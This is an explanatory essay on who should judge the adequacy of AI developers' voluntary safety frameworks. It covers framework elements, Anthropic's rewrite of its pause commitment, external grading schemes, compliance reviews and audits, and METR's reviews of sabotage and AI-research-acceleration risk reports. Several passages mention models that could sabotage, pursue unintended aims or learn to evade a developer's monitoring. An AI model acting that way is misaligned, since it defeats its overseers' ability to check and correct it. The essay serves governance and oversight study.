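# Who should judge whether AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks are adequate

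## What a safety framework is and what it means to call one adequate

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models states which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it will act, and what safeguards it will then apply. One such risk is that a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the first framework in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 eleven other developers had published their own. Each company writes its own framework, sets its own thresholds and keeps the right to change them. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks from leading developers. It remains unsettled who outside the company, if anyone, should have the power to judge a framework adequate, and by what standard.

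### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks and describes nine elements that recur in them.

A framework usually starts from risk domains. The three common ones are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research done by AI systems themselves, which could speed up progress towards every other danger. Coverage of other risks varies widely. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), while Cohere concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

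For each domain, most developers then set capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the developer must add protections. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches High, and during development as well if the model reaches Critical. Companies that name the same danger still set different thresholds for it. OpenAI measures the novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, and Microsoft grades the help by the training of the person who receives it.

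Developers use evaluations to test whether a model has reached a threshold. Timing matters, and so does elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do, because a weak effort can make a capable model look harmless. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks, fewer than for any other element. One main kind of safeguard protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run without restrictions. The other governs how the model is used, for instance with classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers.

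The remaining parts cover what happens when safeguards are not ready and how the framework can change. Nine of the twelve companies give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve have provisions for updating the framework, including the four that give no conditions for halting development.

### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

The early frameworks took the form of if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that in 2023 he and METR wanted to give companies a reason to build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to move people towards a shared view of the risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months of Anthropic's.

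Governments took up the idea in May 2024, when the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul and sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Each company could choose where to set its thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations also agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds, but the frameworks METR compared at the end of 2025 still used thresholds the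 companies had set themselves.

The signatories had agreed to publish their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025, but not all of them had produced a framework by December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai among the signatories, and none of the five appears on METR's list from that month. The companies that did publish frameworks have kept revising them. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

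### Four questions about a framework

People who ask whether a developer's safety framework "works" may be asking any of four questions. The first is whether the framework is adequate, meaning that it would keep risk acceptably low by some stated standard if the developer followed it. The second is whether the developer complies with it, whatever its quality. The third is whether the developer's public statements about its tests and safeguards are true. The fourth is whether all developers' frameworks together are enough.

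Two invented developers with equally capable models show how much the answers can differ. Alder's framework covers cyberattacks only. It requires Alder to test each model once, before release, and requires action only if the model can shut down a national power grid without human help. The framework's one safeguard is a filter on certain words, and it sets no condition for halting. Alder has never missed a test. Birch's framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Birch must test every three months and must withdraw a model if the matching safeguards are not ready. Last spring Birch ran its biology tests eleven days late, and the model was below the threshold.

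| Who reviews | Report on Alder | Report on Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance reviewer | No breaches | One breach: biology tests eleven days late |
| Adequacy reviewer | Poor: no biology tests, a cyber threshold far too high, no condition for halting | Good by most standards, with room for argument about particular thresholds |
| Reviewer of public statements | "We follow our framework" is true; "our framework keeps the public safe" has no support | True if Birch disclosed the late tests, false if it claimed a perfect year |
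| Reviewer of the industry as a whole | Leaves a gap that other developers' safeguards cannot close | Guards against misuse of Birch's own models only |

A reader who saw only the compliance reports would trust Alder more. A company that knew its readers saw nothing else would have a reason to promise little, because that is the easiest way to keep a clean record. The last row matters because someone who wants help with a pathogen and is blocked by Birch's safeguards can turn to Alder, so an adequate framework at one company may do little for the public if a rival's is inadequate.

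### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause

Anthropic reported a real lapse like Birch's. In its review of the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, still posted on the page where it logs changes to the policy, the company said it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months, saying that a tight schedule had led to rushed testing. The new rule may well have been better, but it also meant that the same delay would no longer have been a breach.

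The change of February 2026 was much larger. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the level of capability they had reached. This commitment had an exception, though many readers took it as unconditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace the exception through successive versions of the policy. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, but it would then have to press the US government for regulation.

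Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Making a strong argument that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely is now a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow such recommendations alone. It still commits to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon match them can also make a strong case for safety. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and committed to new disclosures, chiefly a risk report every three to six months in which it must assess the overall risk its models pose and explain why it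 went ahead.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. First, thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company could not provide the protections needed at higher capability levels. The clearest case was defence against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible". All three reasons reflected a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if a careful one pauses and the others do not.

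Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that a company can describe its risk more candidly if it is only required to describe it. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

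Critics answer that people had relied on the pledge. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly but concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He quotes Oliver Habryka, who reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Williams and Freund worry that a published admission of high risk will never alarm the public the way an actual pause would, and that Anthropic will in the meantime be judging its own work. On balance, they still favour a policy the company intends to keep.

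Habryka agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks the company should answer for breaking its promise. If they are both right about the policy, a reviewer who had held Anthropic strictly to the old text would have enforced a bad rule. Checking conduct against the new text would not show whether the new rule is better. A compliance reviewer would also have had no grounds to object to the switch, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

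Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The timing is not obvious evidence of bad faith, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold. But only someone entitled to judge the framework's content could say whether the higher threshold was sound.

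Anthropic's main argument also changes the standard. The old policy aimed to keep the risk from the company's own models acceptably low, whereas the new one gives weight to what other developers are doing. Every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, each may comply with its own framework while the combined risk stays high. Karnofsky says "We can't leave this up to the companies", and Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

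### What a reviewer may have the power to do

Third parties can hold very different amounts of power. From least to most, a reviewer may be able:

- to see, by reading unpublished test results or risk reports
- to advise, by recommending changes that the developer is free to ignore
- to publish a grade, so that customers, employees and legislators learn the reviewer's opinion (several groups already score frameworks from the outside)
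- to certify, where a developer needs the reviewer's approval to obtain something it wants, such as insurance or a licence
- to order a change in the framework or the safeguards
- to halt development or deployment.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows a test of accountability from political theory that helps to sort these powers. Accountability requires information about what the company does, a forum where the company must justify itself, and a body that can impose consequences. A reviewer who can only see what the company does meets just the first condition. One who can advise or publish may start an argument, but the company need not reply. Certification is the first of these powers that lets the reviewer impose consequences. Rost's example of a regulator that meets all three conditions is the US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises medical devices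 before sale and can require label changes, recall devices or withdraw authorisation.

Anthropic's policy puts outsiders well below that level. About once a year the company commissions a third party to check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". External reviewers of a risk report receive a nearly unredacted text, assess its reasoning and the overall level of risk, and publish their disagreements. Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a report covers models capable of dramatically accelerating research and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who choose part of Anthropic's board, can also request one and must approve the reviewers. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate, whatever the reviewers write.

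A reviewer's power is separate from the questions it may ask. An authority could have the power to fine a developer heavily for breaching its framework but no say over whether a framework as thin as Alder's is adequate. A small nonprofit could publish a scathing judgement of Alder's thresholds but be unable to make the company change them.

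## Grading frameworks from published documents

Anyone can grade a published safety framework without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot stop them from publishing the grade. But a grader who works only from published documents sees only what the developer chose to include.

### The 2024 rubric

The first attempts to grade companies came before most frameworks existed. Before the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies' statements against 42 practices the UK government had proposed. Google DeepMind got 75%, losing marks mainly because it was still preparing its policy on scaling up models, and Meta got 48%.

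*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the first full grading scheme. It proposes seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators for graders to look for. Only four companies had published frameworks when it came out. Alaga and colleagues hoped that public grades would push companies to compete on safety, and that regulators could practise grading, which they might soon need to do.

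| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments, the developer's competence, resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
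| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review, audits of implementation |

Credibility is, in effect, the likelihood that a framework is adequate. To grade it, an expert traces how the framework's threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards are supposed to keep risk low, then examines the evidence for each step. Following today's best practice does not guarantee a good grade. The authors acknowledge that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

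They do not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two graders could agree completely about what a framework would achieve and still grade it differently because one tolerates more risk.

Each criterion receives a grade from A to F. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal and that the company's effort clearly matches the stakes, while an F means that almost every part needs work. The paper suggests three ways to assign the grades. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than twenty, grade each framework separately, and the organisers report the average and the spread. In a Delphi study, the experts also read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their grades. This can improve the arguments, but participants may just adopt the view of the most prominent person in the room. In an audit, graders also see confidential documents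 and interview staff, so they no longer rely only on what the company has published.

The authors advised against a single overall grade. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it earned an A for everything else. For anyone who still wants one number, they offered a formula that multiplies the three categories:

overall = (w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

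A very low score lowers a product much more than it lowers an average. Suppose one framework would barely reduce risk, so it scores 0.1 for effectiveness, but it scores 0.9 for both adherence and assurance. A mediocre framework scores 0.5 on all three. The ineffective framework has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.5, but the lower product, 0.08 against 0.13. The weights don't affect the ranking by product, because they multiply every framework's score by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise the effectiveness score to a power greater than one.

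### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management. In July 2025 it released ratings of companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. At the end of that year it released a study of twelve developers' frameworks, including the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite.

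SaferAI took its criteria from an earlier paper in which its founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues adapted risk-management standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. SaferAI calls this an aspirational benchmark. It expected a young industry to score low and wanted to measure how far the industry was from normal practice in older ones.

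SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks. Its first ratings, in October 2024, also counted research papers and model cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. SaferAI dropped these because a paper may describe a single experiment that the company never repeated, and because large companies publish far more than small ones. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. A criterion that the framework never mentions scores 0%, a bare mention scores 10%, and the scale rises through 25, 50, 75 and 90 to 100%.

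On risk tolerance, for example, the graders look for a statement of the most risk the company is willing to accept in each risk domain, which can be a description of a scenario. Meta got 75% because it lists catastrophic outcomes that it "must strive to prevent" in each domain, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI got 50% because it gives a figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but doesn't state a tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

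This criterion makes up about 2.3% of the overall score. It is a third of a sub-score that counts for 80% of the marks for setting a risk tolerance. Those marks make up 35% of the analysis and evaluation group, which is a quarter of the total. The 65-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind on this criterion therefore comes to about 1.5 points overall. Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, so a different reading of a few sentences could have reversed their order.

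Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No developer scored above 50% in any of the four groups. None expressed its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Nine of the twelve scored zero on searching for previously unidentified kinds of risk.

SaferAI also calculated that a developer would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice from its peers' frameworks on every criterion. This composite framework scores highest on governance, at 75% against a median of 20%. Companies in banking, nuclear power and aviation have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and SaferAI suggests that AI developers have simply not adopted them. The composite scores only 39% on analysis and evaluation, perhaps because nobody yet has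 good methods for setting a risk tolerance for AI.

The composite makes it harder for a developer to argue that better commitments are impossible, since some company has already published each of them. It is weaker evidence that a single developer could keep them all. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading in capability had the best score. SaferAI acknowledges that companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

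Two developers revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the final version, in August, it wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement, and it dropped the commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations.

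Google DeepMind had said it would act if AI substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The third version of its framework dropped the figure and referred to "historical rates" instead. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to weigh the risk of a release against what competitors were already doing. SaferAI does not claim that either company became less careful in practice. A revision may correct a badly judged commitment, but neither company gave reasons that would let an outsider tell whether its changes were corrections or simply weakened its commitments.

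### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on a panel's judgement. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The seven panellists include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, a governance researcher; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode.

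The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Panellists then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to produce an overall grade.

For safety frameworks, the panel used SaferAI's four groups of criteria as its indicators, and SaferAI supplied the evidence behind its own ratings. The panellists did all the grading. Five companies appear in both assessments.

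| Developer | SaferAI's score, end of 2025 | Panel's grade for safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

DeepSeek and Mistral, which have published no framework, received an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none either but got a D− because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams.

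Panellists praised Anthropic for the detail of its definitions and thresholds, but one judged that its "retreat on its safety framework has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Panellists made similar complaints about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which had weakened promises to pause or made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. Thresholds were rarely quantitative, and reviewers often could not tell who had the authority to stop a release. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety.

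Between December 2025 and summer 2026, only Meta's overall grade rose, from D to D+. The grades of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud did not change. Z.ai fell to D−, xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F, and OpenAI fell from C+ to C on the scorecard. OpenAI's average was 2.28, slightly below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the text of the same edition still lists its grade as C+. A change this small means little, especially because the institute had added two indicators on current harms and a new panellist since December.

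### Whether the grades measure adequacy

SaferAI acknowledges that it scores whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A developer can earn marks for defining its thresholds clearly even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model. For example, Alder, the invented developer that acts only if its model can shut down a national power grid without human help, would get some credit because its threshold is fairly clear. Checking whether safeguards work as intended would require internal documents and test data, which readers of published frameworks don't have.

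Scores also depend on the criteria. Google DeepMind received 75% in 2023, when graders compared a broad set of company statements with government recommendations. Two years later it received 20% from SaferAI, which compared one document with the practices of the nuclear and aviation industries. Because the criteria differed, the lower score does not mean that the company's safety work collapsed.

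The weight given to each group of criteria can decide which company ranks first. In SaferAI's study, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, largely because it scored 49% on governance to OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for 10% of the total instead of 25%, and each of the other three groups for 30%, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 31%. Neither set of weights is obviously better. But no reasonable weighting would close the gap between Anthropic and Cohere.

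Graders may also disagree about what a good framework would contain. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change to its pause commitment, but Karnofsky and even his critic Habryka considered the original commitment unworkable. Under the 2024 rubric, such a strict pledge might gain marks for credibility but lose them for feasibility, because Alaga and colleagues warn against relying on promises that a company will be unable to keep. SaferAI's list has no criterion for feasibility, and its graders mark down phrases such as "we may consider", so a developer that promised more than it could deliver would score higher than one that was candid about its doubts.

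It is hard to know how far graders agree. SaferAI's researchers discussed and revised their scores until few disagreements remained, so the published figures do not show whether separate graders would reach the same result. The institute keeps individual panellists' grades confidential. The two assessments produced similar rankings, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so because the panel started from SaferAI's indicators and evidence. AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard that looked at a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

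SaferAI attributes this difference to its focus on explicit commitments, which Meta's framework contains in greater detail. But this focus can reward good writing. SaferAI ranked xAI second of the twelve for modelling how harm could come about, partly because xAI's framework sets out five concrete steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. The institute's panel also found some useful threat modelling in the framework, but the institute saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

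Developers with low scores can object that their frameworks leave out their best safety work. Campos concedes that Google does some good safety research, but says it scores poorly because it makes few solid commitments. SaferAI replies that it chose practices developers ought to document publicly. Written commitments give regulators, investors and the public something to check, and companies that avoid detail for fear of legal liability are avoiding the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. On this view, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management, whatever else the company may be doing.

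This is a good reason to grade the document, but the grade still does not measure how dangerous the company's models are. A company can also do less than it has committed to. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI concedes that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company that writes little from a careless one that writes well. The institute tries to learn more through its survey, but it cannot verify the answers and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

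### Whether grades have changed any framework

The case for public grading depends partly on companies responding to it, and so far there is little sign that they have changed their frameworks because of a grade. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. By the end of the year, none of the five had a higher score, although Google DeepMind and xAI had since published new versions of their frameworks. Anthropic's score fell by a point, probably because of a small change in scoring, since it had not revised its policy since May.

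The most suggestive case of a grade influencing a developer involves a whistleblowing policy rather than a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done, and listed this among the modest steps that could raise Anthropic's score. Anthropic had published one by the 2026 edition. The grade may have helped, but the timing alone cannot show that it did, and publishing a whistleblowing policy is much easier than lowering a capability threshold.

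Pressures other than grading explain the changes to frameworks at least as well. Five companies published fuller versions before the institute's 2026 edition, and the institute itself links these to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Companies also copy one another. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some developers have adopted classifiers against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic already had SaferAI's highest score in February 2026 but still dropped its pledge to pause.

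SaferAI helped write one of the twelve frameworks it graded, that of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates. It disclosed its role but still graded the framework, which came third with 24%.

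## Reviewers with access inside the company

A developer can let outsiders read its internal documents, question its staff and test models it has not released. These reviewers can check many things that a grader of published frameworks must take on trust, but the developer decides whom to admit and on what conditions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what information they receive and how much time they have. They found that evaluators often get little of all three. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

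Researchers have proposed two main designs for reviews with inside access. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. A frontier AI audit is broader and can also compare the company's practices with the law and industry best practice.

### Compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would have to decide before commissioning a compliance review. It leaves the adequacy of frameworks to a separate kind of review.

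The company first has to choose a reviewer. All but the simplest of the paper's versions pair one of the Big Four accounting firms with technical experts, because accounting firms know how to run a review and evaluation organisations such as METR know how to test a model.

Organisation charts and published policies show how a company intends to govern itself. Internal reports show what procedures it has set up, and interviews can reveal whether staff follow them. To check a technical commitment, such as a promise to monitor how people use a model, a reviewer may have to inspect code and monitoring systems.

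Some commitments are too loosely worded to check, so the reviewer may translate them into "controls", specific items that are either in place or not. For example, Birch, the invented developer that must test every three months, could be required to keep dated records showing that no model went longer than that between tests.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and subject experts |
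| Evidence | Charts and published policies | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems and fuller evidence of daily practice |
| Method | Read the framework as written | Light set of controls | Full set of controls |
| Made public | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report |
| Effect of a breach | None | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
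| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The public would learn almost nothing from a minimalist review, because the company could disclose that the review took place but not what the reviewer found. They would learn much more from a comprehensive review, but only about whether the company complied with its framework.

The case for these reviews rests mostly on experience in other industries. Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Some tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management, though others may censor themselves.

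Companies also have a legitimate security reason to limit access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. An insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach data belonging to the bank Capital One. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. The usual precautions are to log which files reviewers open, divide sensitive material among them and keep some documents in a supervised room.

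### Frontier AI audits and assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader review. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Under this proposal, auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. An auditor could therefore point out that Alder, the invented developer with the weak framework, does not test for biological weapons although its leading competitors do. This would partly assess adequacy, but an auditor who relied on best practice alone would find little to criticise if the whole industry's practice were too weak.

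The audit covers the whole company, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and the models that only its own staff use. Brundage and colleagues argue that a rigorous test of one model can still mislead, because a model can cause harm without being released.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly to the properties of a particular system. Such an audit can find faults in that system, but it cannot establish that the company manages risk well overall or has disclosed everything relevant.
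- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller look at risk across the organisation. It can support conclusions about the company as well as its models, though the auditor still has to take some things on trust.
- **AAL-3** leaves fewer assumptions untested and takes in the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. It still falls short of the assurance against deception that only the highest level provides.
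- **AAL-4** allows the auditor to rule out deception by the company on any matter important enough to affect the findings.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

A higher level makes the findings more certain, but it does not raise the standard the company has to meet. An AAL-4 audit limited to compliance could establish with great confidence that Alder follows a bad framework. Findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers often change their models and the surrounding software. The paper therefore recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change.

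### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early pilots of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and calls for formal arrangements and access commitments. Since October 2025, METR has also published reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments, for which it had access to material that Anthropic left out of the public versions.

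METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing significantly to a later catastrophe through their own autonomous actions. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public version would leave out. But it had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it did not think the procedure would work if a developer tried to game it.

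METR (2026) next reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again working from an unredacted text. It published reviews of two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix explaining how the reviews differed.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered the danger that AI could automate AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR assessed whether Anthropic had clearly explained the evidence for each major claim, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself agreed. Separating these questions is useful because a conclusion may be right even if the published argument for it is poor. METR had seen some evidence that was missing from the report, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have omitted that evidence.

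The clearest disagreement concerned the August 2026 risk report. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and the public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but the private version also said that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

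In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers who had only the public report could not have seen how close the estimate was to the threshold.

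METR made this review during a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

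Outsiders can check only part of this conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still allowed to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

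Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues' work, went further than the August review. In a comment quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against its policy, but the company still decides that itself. These reviews tested claims Anthropic made under its framework, not whether a doubling is the right threshold.

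### Six days at OpenAI

METR had less freedom at OpenAI. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications teams to approve the published post. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

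METR concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was another judgement under a framework the company had written. METR also warned that a pre-release evaluation could not show whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because determining that would require deep access to internal systems.

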